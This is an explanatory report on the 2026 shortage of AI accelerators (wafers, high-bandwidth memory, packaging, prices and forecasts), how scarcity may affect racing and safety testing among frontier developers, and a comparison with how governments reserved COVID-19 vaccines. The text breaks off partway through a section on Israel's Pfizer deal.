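# International compute scarcity and racing between AI developers

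## Accelerators, racing and the vaccine comparison

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) need very large numbers of specialised chips, and in 2026 they cannot buy as many as they want. A few manufacturers in East Asia and the United States make the scarce parts, buyers from many countries compete for them, and governments increasingly decide who may buy. AI safety researchers want to know how this competition changes the buyers' behaviour. A company that is short of chips and has rivals close behind might release its next system sooner and test it less. The shortage might also slow the whole field, which would leave more time for testing. Evidence from AI is recent and patchy, so it helps to look at the competition for COVID-19 vaccines between 2020 and 2023, which researchers have had time to study.

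### What the chips are for

An accelerator is a chip that does many calculations at the same time. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it performs well, and an accelerator finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor because it handles those adjustments in parallel. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip that engineers first designed for drawing images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the present era of AI to about 2010–2012, when researchers began training on GPUs. Google designs its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium.

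Compute is the computing power available to a developer, mostly from accelerators that it owns or rents. Sastry and colleagues list it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. A company can copy a dataset or code for almost nothing, and a thousand people can use the copies at once. By contrast, an accelerator sits in one building, its owner can refuse to share it, and an hour it uses for one job is unavailable for others. Supply is also inelastic, hardly rising in the short run however high the price goes, chiefly because new chip factories take years to build.

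A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta as the frontier developers with the most resources.

The training run that produces a finished model accounts for a small part of an AI developer's spending on research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with about 10 per cent going to the final runs behind the models it released. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. They found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed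 their spending, MiniMax (about 23 per cent) and Z.ai (about 12 per cent). The exact shares are uncertain because they depend on assumptions about rental prices and how heavily the chips were used, but the estimates for final runs are well below half in all three cases.

Serving customers also takes compute, since every chatbot answer uses some chip time. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and that an estimated less than a third of this went to serving customers.

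Safety work also uses compute. Developers run a new model through thousands of trial situations to see whether it will, for example, help someone make a weapon or deceive the person in charge of it. They run software to monitor its output and experiment with training methods that might make it more reliable. The amounts look small. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic put the share at about 6 per cent of its AI research compute for the week of 13–20 July. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers one company for one week, safety work may need people's time more than chips, and nobody has established what the right share would be. A series of such figures would be more useful. If the share dropped whenever a rival released a model, that would be a bad sign whatever the starting level.

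All these jobs draw on the same pool of chips. Anthropic uses Trainium chips, TPUs and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software the company uses to decide which job runs on which chip. The chips are not perfectly interchangeable, since a large training run needs thousands of them linked together and answering a customer's question does not. But managers can move some chips from one use to another, and people inside the companies fight over how to divide them. "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026.

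The remark appears in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper lists what a developer can do when compute runs short: tighten limits on customers, raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or serve a worse product. Anthropic tightened its customer limits at peak hours in March 2026. The paper doesn't list safety work separately, but safety work uses the same compute and, unlike serving paying customers, brings in no immediate revenue.

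### Racing and cutting corners

Racing means going faster than one would choose to alone because a rival might get there first, so speed by itself does not prove that a company is racing. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found Anthropic improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as a year earlier. During METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Although this looks like a company caught in a race, METR's researchers attributed much of the acceleration to the help AI now gives with research, which would also speed up a company with no rivals.

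The better test is what a developer would do if the others stopped, and Anthropic's statements are more useful for this. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that the company would pause development only if rival labs at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In September, Anthropic published figures on its own research, oversight and use of compute in the post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and said it would expect them to shift if developers coordinated on a slower pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the company's prospectus for investors, concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do AI research. Taken at face value, this fits the definition of racing. It should be discounted somewhat, because a company that wants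 to go fast for its own reasons also has a motive to blame its rivals.

An agreement to slow down could shift much of a developer's compute away from capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more able. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes a way to audit developers' chips, illustrates this with two made-up disclosures. The developer puts 66 per cent of its compute into capabilities research without an agreement, but only 20 per cent under one, with 51 per cent going to customers. No one has measured this shift at a real company.

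Cutting safety corners is narrower than racing. It means doing less safety work than the developer itself had judged necessary, in order to save time or free up chips. Suppose a company plans eight weeks of tests before it releases a model, to check whether the model gives dangerous help to criminals and whether it follows instructions when it works unattended. In week three, a rival announces a release for the following month. The company drops the slowest tests and releases its model in week five. The model may turn out to be safe, but the company has accepted a risk it would not have taken without the rival's announcement. Managers could create a similar risk while keeping the eight-week schedule if they gave half of the testers' chips to the team building the next model.

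Racing does not always lead developers to cut corners on testing. A developer can respond to a rival by hiring people or buying chips and leave its tests unchanged, and a company with no rivals can skimp on testing because it is careless or short of money. So neither racing nor thin testing proves the other. Outsiders also rarely see a developer's original plan, which makes it hard to say whether the developer fell short of it.

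### Which way a shortage pushes

Scarcity might intensify the rivalry, because if the world can make only so many accelerators this year, a chip that one developer gets is unavailable to another. CNAS calls the present allocation zero-sum. In March 2026, for example, when sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China stalled, Nvidia moved the manufacturing capacity to newer chips for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders. More chips also mean better models and more customers, whose payments buy the next batch of chips, so a developer that falls behind one year may have less to bid with the next. A week of testing then sets a developer back further than it would in a market where anyone could buy more chips the next month. Some developers must also bid for capacity that their competitors own. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and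 Microsoft, from which it rents compute, are also competitors and could "prioritize their own compute needs".

Holders of scarce chips do not always keep them for themselves, however. SpaceX builds its own AI models, and Epoch AI ranks it as probably fifth among the leading developers by compute in 2025, yet it rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Forlini puts Anthropic's share of that business at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. At least at that price, SpaceX would evidently rather be paid by a rival than slow it down, which weakens the idea that companies use every chip to hold back competitors.

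Scarcity might also dampen the rivalry, for instance by slowing every developer. By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow faster than the world's supply because so much of it was left for them to take. Once the leaders hold most of the world's accelerators, they can expand only as fast as that supply grows. Analysts disagree on whether research would slow as much as purchasing. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, whose argument Tom's Hardware summarises, sees a chance that AI systems improving their own software would not reach a compute limit until late in the process. Epoch AI responds that the process stalls if compute and intellectual work are complements, meaning that more of one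 is of little use without more of the other.

If the whole field slowed down, a leading developer would use up less of its lead by testing carefully. A developer that is three months ahead of its nearest rival and spends six weeks on tests uses up about half of its lead. If a shortage doubles the time that everything else takes, the lead becomes six months, and the same tests use up a quarter of it. The gain shrinks if the tests also have to wait for chips, and it disappears if they take twice as long too.

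A shortage could also ease the pressure on the leading developer, which has little to fear from rivals that cannot get the chips to catch up. OpenAI's $5 billion compares with the $141 million of research compute that Denain and Wu count at MiniMax and the $216 million at Z.ai, over slightly later twelve-month periods. But this gap probably overstates how safe the leader is, because a follower can skip much of the experimenting by learning what works from frontier developers. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model, Claude, to learn from. A shortage that removes the stragglers may also leave two or three leaders nearly level, each afraid of losing by a few weeks. The closeness of the competitors matters a good deal in formal models of AI races, so the same shortage might ease the pressure on one developer and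 increase it on another.

### Why vaccines

In 2020 governments had no vaccine against COVID-19. A small number of companies had promising candidates, and nobody knew which would work. Rich countries signed contracts for hundreds of millions of doses before the trials had finished, often with several makers at once. When the first vaccines were approved late that year, manufacturers could not meet demand, and the countries with early contracts got most of the early doses. Many poorer countries relied on COVAX, a global pool for buying and sharing vaccines, and waited months for their first deliveries and longer for enough doses.

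The vaccine market resembled the chip market in having few makers, slow factories, and buyers who reserved supply before it existed. It is a useful comparison because it is better documented. Governments bid against one another more or less openly, their contracts and export restrictions left documents, and researchers could measure the results in doses, dates and deaths. By contrast, most accelerator contracts are private, and there is no agreed measure of the harm caused by rushed safety testing.

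The comparison has limits, some of them serious. Governments bought the vaccines, whereas companies buy most of the accelerators and governments influence the market through subsidies and export rules. A vaccine dose is used once, while a chip works for years and its owner can rent it out or take it back. A country gained little from its neighbour's lack of vaccine, and probably lost by it because infections travel, but an AI developer may gain a good deal from a rival's lack of chips. Vaccine buyers could therefore hoard because they feared running short, without wanting to hold anyone else back. Sharing schemes that failed even under those conditions may do worse when buyers benefit from their rivals' shortages.

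The vaccine comparison is weakest on safety. Vaccine makers tested their own products, but a regulator had to authorise them before the public received them. In AI, the developers buying scarce compute do the testing, and Chan and Huamani note that the Trump administration has encouraged developers in the United States to police themselves. The vaccine years are good evidence on how buyers behave in a shortage and which ways of sharing hold up, but the regulator's role makes them much weaker evidence on whether a shortage makes developers careless.

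## Why accelerator supply cannot rise quickly

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators, but other companies manufacture them. Their designs all need the same three inputs: logic wafers, which carry the processors; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processors data; and advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one chip. Because each accelerator needs all three, the scarcest input limits how many the world can make in a given year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, then memory, and logic was likely to tighten next. By the autumn of 2026 suppliers were short of all three.

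### Logic wafers

A logic die is the piece of silicon that does an accelerator's calculations. A chip factory, or fab, makes many dies at once on a silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' chip designs, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. It names each generation of its technology in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. It makes Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators on 4 nm lines, and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and Google's seventh-generation TPU on 3 nm lines, where capacity is especially short.

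Estimates of TSMC's 3 nm capacity at the end of 2026 range from 140,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said demand was about three times what the company could produce. The company had little spare capacity by then. CNAS reports that use of its 3 nm lines rose from about 70 per cent of planned capacity in early 2025 to 100 per cent or more by the end of the year, partly because TSMC put off maintenance.

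For a while AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers of accelerators (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. On the 3 nm lines, however, AI companies are running out of other buyers to outbid. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures IFP cites, expected AI to take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Once AI companies buy nearly all of a line's output, a higher bid mostly takes wafers from another AI company.

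More output then has to come from new fabs. CNAS estimates that construction takes two to four years, sometimes longer, largely because clean rooms take so long to build. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Wei said it takes more than five years to go from developing a new technology to producing it in high volume. TSMC is also adding 3 nm fabs, although it normally avoids expanding a generation that has already reached its planned capacity. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's October call, reports that one new fab in Taiwan should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year. Two more, in Taiwan and Japan, should follow in 2028. Meanwhile TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work. This is practical because the two generations share 85 to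 90 per cent of their tools, but it leaves less capacity for chips that still need the 5 nm lines.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ordinary working memory (DRAM) built as a stack of eight or twelve thin dies, with copper connections running up through them so that the processor beside the stack can read a great deal of data at once. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. According to CNAS, a gigabyte of HBM uses three to four times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, so a maker that switches wafers to HBM loses far more standard DRAM than the HBM it gains. Newer accelerators also carry more HBM. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes and its later B300 has 288. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of accelerator component costs rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two thirds by the end of 2025.

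SK Hynix told investors on 28 October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). It also called its DRAM and HBM output effectively sold out through 2029. But its signed contracts, with 14 customers, cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest depends on orders still under negotiation, which the company considers very likely to go through. Samsung said a day later that it had sold all its HBM for 2027 and that customers were still asking for more (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*). Micron had said in December 2025 that it could meet between half and two thirds of its customers' demand for memory.

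Supply is growing nonetheless. IFP reports that Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50 per cent during 2026, to around 250,000 wafers a month. SK Hynix expects its M15X plant at Cheongju to reach full output at the end of the year (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). But memory output will rise by less than the number of wafers, because Samsung's next generations of HBM have bigger dies and need more wiring steps, and SK Hynix finds it harder than before to fit more memory onto each wafer.

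### Advanced packaging

Almost every leading accelerator goes through a TSMC process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon, with much denser wiring than an ordinary circuit board allows. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. Their share fell to 80 to 85 per cent as TSMC expanded during 2025.

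In May 2026 CNAS cited SemiAnalysis's description of packaging as "tight but easing". In July, however, TSMC's C. C. Wei told investors that the packaging shortage was limiting his customers' growth, and *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) found no relief by mid-September. Nvidia had booked 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of what analysts expected TSMC to produce. Google got less than it wanted, and analysts reportedly cut their forecast of its 2026 accelerator production from four million chips to three million because of packaging.

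TSMC has not said how long a packaging plant takes to build. It is building 13 fabs in Taiwan, a total that covers both leading-edge chips and packaging. The easing in 2025 suggests that packaging can grow faster than wafer output. Other companies can also take some of the work. Amkor, an American firm, packages H200s under an agreement with TSMC, and Wei said in July that he would welcome competition from Intel's packaging technology because more packaging would let TSMC sell more wafers.

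### Why the makers expand cautiously

A fab costs billions of dollars and earns nothing until it produces in volume, years after the company commits to building it. The company has to guess what demand will be by then, and chipmakers have recently guessed wrong.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to other customers. When car sales recovered, the carmakers could not get the capacity back, and in 2021 cars worth tens of thousands of dollars stood unfinished because they lacked chips costing a few dollars each. CNAS cites an estimate that this cost the industry $210 billion that year. Meanwhile, customers afraid of running short had ordered the same chips more than once. Chipmakers expanded in response and ended up with spare capacity and heavy losses.

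Double ordering makes sense for each buyer. Suppose a company needs 100 chips and expects its supplier to fill only half of every order. It orders 200, or it orders 100 from each of two suppliers and plans to cancel whichever order would arrive later. If every buyer does the same, total orders are twice the real need. When chipmakers finish building new capacity and deliveries improve, buyers cancel their surplus orders and much of the apparent demand disappears.

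Wei described a milder version of this problem in July. He assumed that each customer's forecast was honest, but said that customers are ambitious and "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand and checks customers' progress on their data centres so that its chips do not end up in storage. By October it had sent teams to look at construction and power supply at American sites, and their reports were good.

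The same doubt applies to the figures for today's shortage, because "three times capacity" and "twice supply" reflect what customers asked for, and outsiders cannot tell how much of that is padding. Duplicate orders are probably less common for leading-edge wafers than they were for car chips, since a designer cannot easily take the same order to a second manufacturer. According to Wei, a customer needs about five years to adopt a new manufacturer's technology and reach volume production. Memory buyers, however, can ask three suppliers for the same thing. SK Hynix guards against this by taking deposits and signing contracts that usually run for five years, which makes phantom orders expensive.

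Memory makers have the most reason to be cautious about adding capacity. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three today, after repeated cycles in which high prices attracted investment and the new plants then flooded the market. TSMC and the main memory makers spent less on plant and equipment in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for accelerators. That choice contributed heavily to the present shortage.

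Chipmakers are spending more now. TSMC raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. SK Hynix is building the outer structures of new fabs earlier than planned, but it will open the clean rooms in stages and install machines as demand requires. That could shorten the wait for new output later, and it leaves the company less exposed if orders do not last.

### When one accelerator displaces another

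If suppliers cannot make more of an input that several chips share, using it for one chip leaves less for the others. IFP separates two forms of this. In unit rivalry, two chips need the identical part. Nvidia's H200 and its more powerful B200, for example, take the same kind of memory stack, so a stack used in one cannot go into the other. In capacity rivalry, the parts differ, but roughly 70 per cent or more of the equipment used to make them is the same. The H200 and Vera Rubin, for example, use different generations of HBM, but SK Hynix and Micron make the memory dies for both on the same manufacturing process.

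Competition for the same parts (unit rivalry) takes effect sooner than competition for the capacity to make different parts. Nvidia can decide by itself to put its memory stacks into H200s instead of B200s. To shift capacity from one part to another, it has to get TSMC or the memory makers to change production plans settled long before, so a short run of H200s might displace few other chips by competing for capacity.

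IFP used the distinction to estimate how much computing power American customers would forgo if H200s were made for China. A US rule of January 2026 allowed such sales only if they did not delay American orders. An H200 needs six memory stacks and a B200 needs eight, so each H200 uses the memory for 0.75 of a B200, and making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 B200s. At the precision IFP chose for the comparison, a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion calculations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. For each H200 China receives, American customers would therefore forgo 0.75 × 4,500 = 3,375 trillion calculations a second, about 1.7 times what China gains.

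IFP presents these as maximum figures because they assume that the supply of HBM3e memory is fully inelastic, so every stack in an H200 is taken from another accelerator. If suppliers could make part of the extra memory as additional output, the loss would shrink in proportion. China's gain in computing power would equal American customers' loss if about 59 per cent of the stacks would otherwise have gone into B200s (1,979 ÷ 3,375), and would exceed it at any lower share. HBM was sold out everywhere in early 2026, so the true share was probably well above 59 per cent, though nobody has measured it.

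The calculation also assumes that memory is the only obstacle to making more B200s. If packaging is the tighter constraint, as Wei suggested in July, the memory stacks Nvidia saves by making fewer H200s might go unused. The calculation also covers only newly made H200s. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 in stock in late 2025, and IFP found only weak public evidence that exporting those would deprive American buyers, few of whom were still ordering the chip.

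The B200 comparison has become less useful since March. SK Hynix expected to ship more HBM4, the generation that Vera Rubin uses, than HBM3e by the last quarter of 2026. As production moves over, an H200 competes less with the B200 for finished stacks and more with Vera Rubin for the wafers used to make memory, where the trade-off is slower and harder to quantify. 董 also reports that some customers are switching from stacks of twelve dies to stacks of eight, which SK Hynix explains as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply. The total amount of memory stays the same, but the number of accelerators can rise a little, with less memory in each unless the dies improve.

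### What buyers pay and how long they wait

CNAS, using data from Silicon Data and SemiAnalysis, found that renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier. The median on-demand price of renting an H200 also rose, from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 at the end of 2025, across 28 cloud providers whose prices IFP cites. Accelerators normally get cheaper to rent as better chips arrive, so these increases are evidence of a shortage. The 25 per cent rise in the H200's price does not measure the shortage precisely, because providers' profit margins and competition between them also affect prices.

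Buyers bought very few of these chips new over the same months. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s together fell from a peak of 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, probably because companies equipping new data centres prefer to wait for better chips, while companies that need computing power immediately rent whatever is already running. In February 2026 Nvidia reported that even much of its six-year-old Ampere hardware was sold out in the cloud.

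The shortage has affected prices unevenly further up the supply chain. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and SK Hynix's operating margin reached 80 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. TSMC has been more restrained. Some customers have reportedly offered it double the usual price, but Wei said in July that a sudden four- or fivefold increase would put his customers out of business. He prefers to keep their trust. CNAS reports that TSMC also reserves capacity for long-standing buyers such as Apple, even when that means accepting a lower price. Wafer prices therefore understate scarcity, and a new customer may be unable to get wafers even with plenty of money.

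Customers also reserve supply years in advance. Designers usually approach TSMC two to three years before production on its advanced lines, and some pay in advance. TSMC's 2 nm capacity is booked through 2028, and a planned fourth fab in Arizona was fully booked before construction began. Buyers used to negotiate for HBM only six to twelve months ahead, but SK Hynix now has five-year contracts. Nvidia had a reported backlog of 3.6 million Blackwells in late 2025. In March 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwells and Rubins through 2027 and still fall short of demand.

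### How long the shortage may last

Forecasts of when supply will catch up have tended to move later. In April 2026 Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. In July he expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030, though he was unsure whether it would dip before then. By 15 October he described the gap as still large and could not say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

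The memory shortage is expected to last longer. Samsung, drawing on market researchers' forecasts, expects supply to stay tight in 2028, and SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Both companies benefit from these predictions, because customers who fear a long shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. Construction dates support the predictions for the next year or so, because a fab not yet under construction cannot produce anything in 2027. They are much weaker evidence about 2030, since plants begun today could add supply by then.

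Falling demand could still cause a glut. By late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, which Ganglani attributes to investors' fears that delays in building data centres and doubts about returns would slow spending on AI. The Bank of Korea did not predict that the big American technology companies would cut their investment, but it estimated that a cut could leave South Korean exports as much as $100 billion below earlier forecasts. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, judges that long contracts and limited supply are, for now, replacing the industry's old pattern of boom and bust, but those contracts have not yet been through a downturn. If AI companies did cut back, the deposits would give them a reason to keep taking memory for a time, but SK Hynix's claim to be sold out through 2029 also counts orders that customers have not yet signed.

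## How governments bought and reserved vaccine doses

In 2020, governments paid vaccine makers for doses that did not yet exist, a close precedent for SK Hynix's deposits and five-year contracts. They used advance purchase agreements, which *"No Regrets" Purchasing in a pandemic* (Thornton, Wilson and Gandhi, 2022) defines as binding commitments to buy a product that is not yet available from one supplier, whether or not the buyer still needs it when it arrives. These agreements move risk from the seller to the buyer. The maker can build a production line without knowing how long the pandemic will last, and in return the buyer gets an early claim on the line's output.

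The European Commission signed such contracts on behalf of the EU's member states, and most of the text of two of them is now public. It published a redacted version of its August 2020 contract with AstraZeneca in early 2021, during a dispute over late deliveries. In July 2026, the European Commission (2026) released its November 2020 contract with Pfizer and BioNTech in response to an access request, with the price still redacted.

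### The terms

Under its *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with AstraZeneca, the European Commission paid €336 million up front for 300 million doses of a vaccine that was still in trials. Two thirds was due within five working days of signing, and the rest once AstraZeneca could show how it had used the first instalment. The money was meant to secure ingredients, glass vials and time on filling lines, much of which might have been useless to the EU if the trials had failed. AstraZeneca agreed to sell the doses at cost, which the two sides estimated at €870 million in total, or €2.90 a dose.

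Other buyers paid much more. Thornton and colleagues put the first US agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Moderna and Pfizer at $11.92 billion for 700 million doses, an average of about $17 each. Before the pandemic, global flu vaccine sales were $5–6 billion a year.

Buyers also wanted the right to more doses later. The EU could buy another 100 million from AstraZeneca, at cost, by giving notice after it had seen the first results from the final stage of trials. AstraZeneca therefore had to be ready to supply doses that the EU might never order. The European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) with Pfizer and BioNTech also mentions an extra 100 million doses, on top of a firm order for 200 million, but the companies had sole discretion to refuse, so the EU could do little more than ask for them.

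Pfizer and BioNTech estimated that they would deliver 25 million doses to the EU by the end of 2020, then 40, 60 and 75 million in the next three quarters. If regulators authorised the vaccine after 15 December, the whole schedule moved back by the same number of days. The companies promised only their best reasonable efforts to meet the schedule, and member states could not cancel because of late deliveries. Either side could end the contract if regulators had not authorised the vaccine by 15 August 2021.

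Under the last main term, protection from liability, each member state agreed to cover the companies' legal costs and losses if people claimed the vaccine had harmed them. The protection lapsed if the companies had acted with wilful misconduct, or if a serious manufacturing fault had led regulators to recall or suspend the vaccine. Makers had good reason to insist on this term, because they were about to give a new product to hundreds of millions of people within months, and a rare side effect could have produced thousands of claims. It cost governments nothing at signing, and a state that did not accept it got no doses. Agence Europe's *European Commission criticised for insufficient publication of information on contracts* reported that the EU's General Court criticised the Commission in July 2024 for blacking out much of this part of its contracts.

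### Why buyers ordered more than they needed

Nobody knew in mid-2020 which vaccines would work. Suppose a country of 10 million people needs 20 million doses, and each candidate has a one-in-three chance of succeeding, independently of the others. If the country signs one contract for 20 million doses, it has a two-in-three chance of getting no doses. If it signs a contract of that size for each of five candidates, the chance of getting none falls to (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent. On average it will receive about 33 million doses, but if four candidates succeed it will have 80 million on order, four times what it needs.

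The odds in this example are invented, but governments reasoned similarly. A surplus contract cost far less than several more months of closed businesses and full hospitals. Thornton and colleagues call this "no regrets" buying and argue that critics should judge it by what buyers knew when they signed. More candidates succeeded than almost anyone had expected. The EU bought from eight makers, and five had brought a vaccine to market by mid-2022.

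These orders made other buyers wait longer. Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a month and three rich buyers have each reserved 40 million. A fourth buyer, signing later, waits a year for its first dose. If the first three had reserved only the 20 million that each needed, it would have waited six months. Every government could see this, so each had a reason to sign before the others did. Each new contract gave the remaining governments a stronger reason to hurry. Thornton and colleagues describe a self-reinforcing cascade that is hard for any one buyer to escape.

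An earlier example is the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when 16 EU countries already held advance agreements for vaccine. The first makers supplied vaccine about three months after the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency. For at least the first year, the agreements left too little capacity for the WHO and for countries without contracts.

Vaccine buyers resembled the chip buyers who placed double orders, except that chip buyers could often cancel the duplicates. A member state that refused delivery of its Pfizer doses still owed the rest of the price, so it had to pay for any surplus. Under the Pfizer contract, a state also needed the companies' consent to donate or resell doses, and if it resold them outside the EU it had to refund the Commission's down payment on each one. The AstraZeneca contract was looser and let states donate surplus doses to poorer countries.

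A worldwide pool of buyers would still have had to sign with several makers and accept a surplus if most of them succeeded, because a vaccine that fails in trials fails for every buyer at once. But the pool could have divided the first doses by need, which was the idea behind COVAX.

### How many doses they reserved

*Reserving COVID-19 Vaccines for Global Access*, by So and Woo (BMJ, December 2020), covers the purchases that companies, governments and the press had made public by 15 November 2020, before any of the leading candidates had approval in Europe or the United States. These came to 7.48 billion doses from 13 makers. High-income countries, with 14 per cent of the world's population, had reserved 51 per cent of the doses, or about three and a half per resident, compared with roughly half a dose per person elsewhere.

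Reservations were also out of proportion to cases. Japan, Australia and Canada together had reserved more than a billion doses while accounting for less than 1 per cent of the world's cases. *A Glimmer of Hope for Equitable Global Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines*, a commentary on So and Woo's study by the American consumer group CSPI, reports that Canada had secured nearly five full courses per person. So and Woo estimated that up to 40 per cent of the makers' courses might be left for low- and middle-income countries by the end of 2021 if every candidate succeeded and every factory expanded as planned. They assumed two doses per course for Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, which later went into use as a single dose, and they left out undisclosed deals.

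Researchers at Duke University kept a running tally of confirmed purchases. The table combines figures from the December 2020 (Duke Global Health Innovation Center, 2020), January 2021 and April 2021 (Taylor, 2021) editions of the *Weekly COVID Vaccine Research Update*.

| Buyers | 14 December 2020 | 19 January 2021 | 23 April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | 3.9 billion | 4.2 billion | 4.7 billion |
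| Upper-middle-income countries | 1.0 billion | 1.12 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Lower-middle-income countries | 1.8 billion | 0.41 billion | 0.73 billion |
| Low-income countries | 0 | 0.27 billion | 0.77 billion |
| COVAX | 0.7 billion | 1.07 billion | 1.12 billion |
| Total | 7.4 billion | 7.07 billion | 8.9 billion |

The total in the lower-middle-income row fell by almost 1.4 billion doses in five weeks, probably because the researchers changed which deals they counted as firm. The African Union made the first purchase in the low-income row for its members, many of which are middle-income countries, so that row overstates the doses the poorest countries could expect.

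How much of this was surplus depends on how many people needed vaccinating and how many doses each needed. In January 2021 high-income countries had about 1.25 billion people, 16 per cent of the world's population. Two doses for each person, plus the 10 per cent for wastage that Thornton and colleagues allow, comes to 2.75 billion. Their 4.2 billion reserved doses exceeded that by about 1.45 billion, enough to vaccinate some 660 million people elsewhere. Under the WHO's later target of vaccinating 70 per cent of each population, the surplus rises to about 2.3 billion doses. But if everyone was going to need a third dose, rich countries needed 4.1 billion doses and had almost no surplus.

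In January 2021 nobody knew whether people would need boosters, and some of the vaccines on order had not finished their trials. By June the position was clearer. One tally, reproduced in the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *Duke* (2021), listed 11.9 billion confirmed doses and another 6 billion under negotiation or reserved as options. Thornton and colleagues use a different count of 16 billion doses on order, which they judge was already far above likely demand. Buyers then signed another 43 agreements for 4 billion more.

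A reservation also did not guarantee early delivery. The Duke Global Health Innovation Center's *Vaccine Purchases* page gave the example of Canada, which had made early deals but had received only a fraction of what it had ordered. The figures show who had a legal claim on future output, not who got vaccinated first.

### Israel's deal with Pfizer

Israel, with about nine million people, vaccinated faster than any other country in the first months of 2021. More than two million Israelis, over 22 per cent of the population, had received a first Pfizer dose by mid-January. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that more than half the population had received two doses by April.

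Money is part of the explanation, though reports disagree on how much Israel paid. JNS's *Israeli Health Ministry publishes data-sharing contract inked with Pfizer* (2021) mentions a deal of $237.5 million for 8 million doses, about $30 each. CTech's *Responding to calls for transparency, Israel publishes contract of data-sharing vaccine deal* gives a reported price of $47 "per vaccine", about double what most countries paid, but does not make clear whether that means one dose or two. The supply contract is secret, but Israel almost certainly paid well above the usual price.

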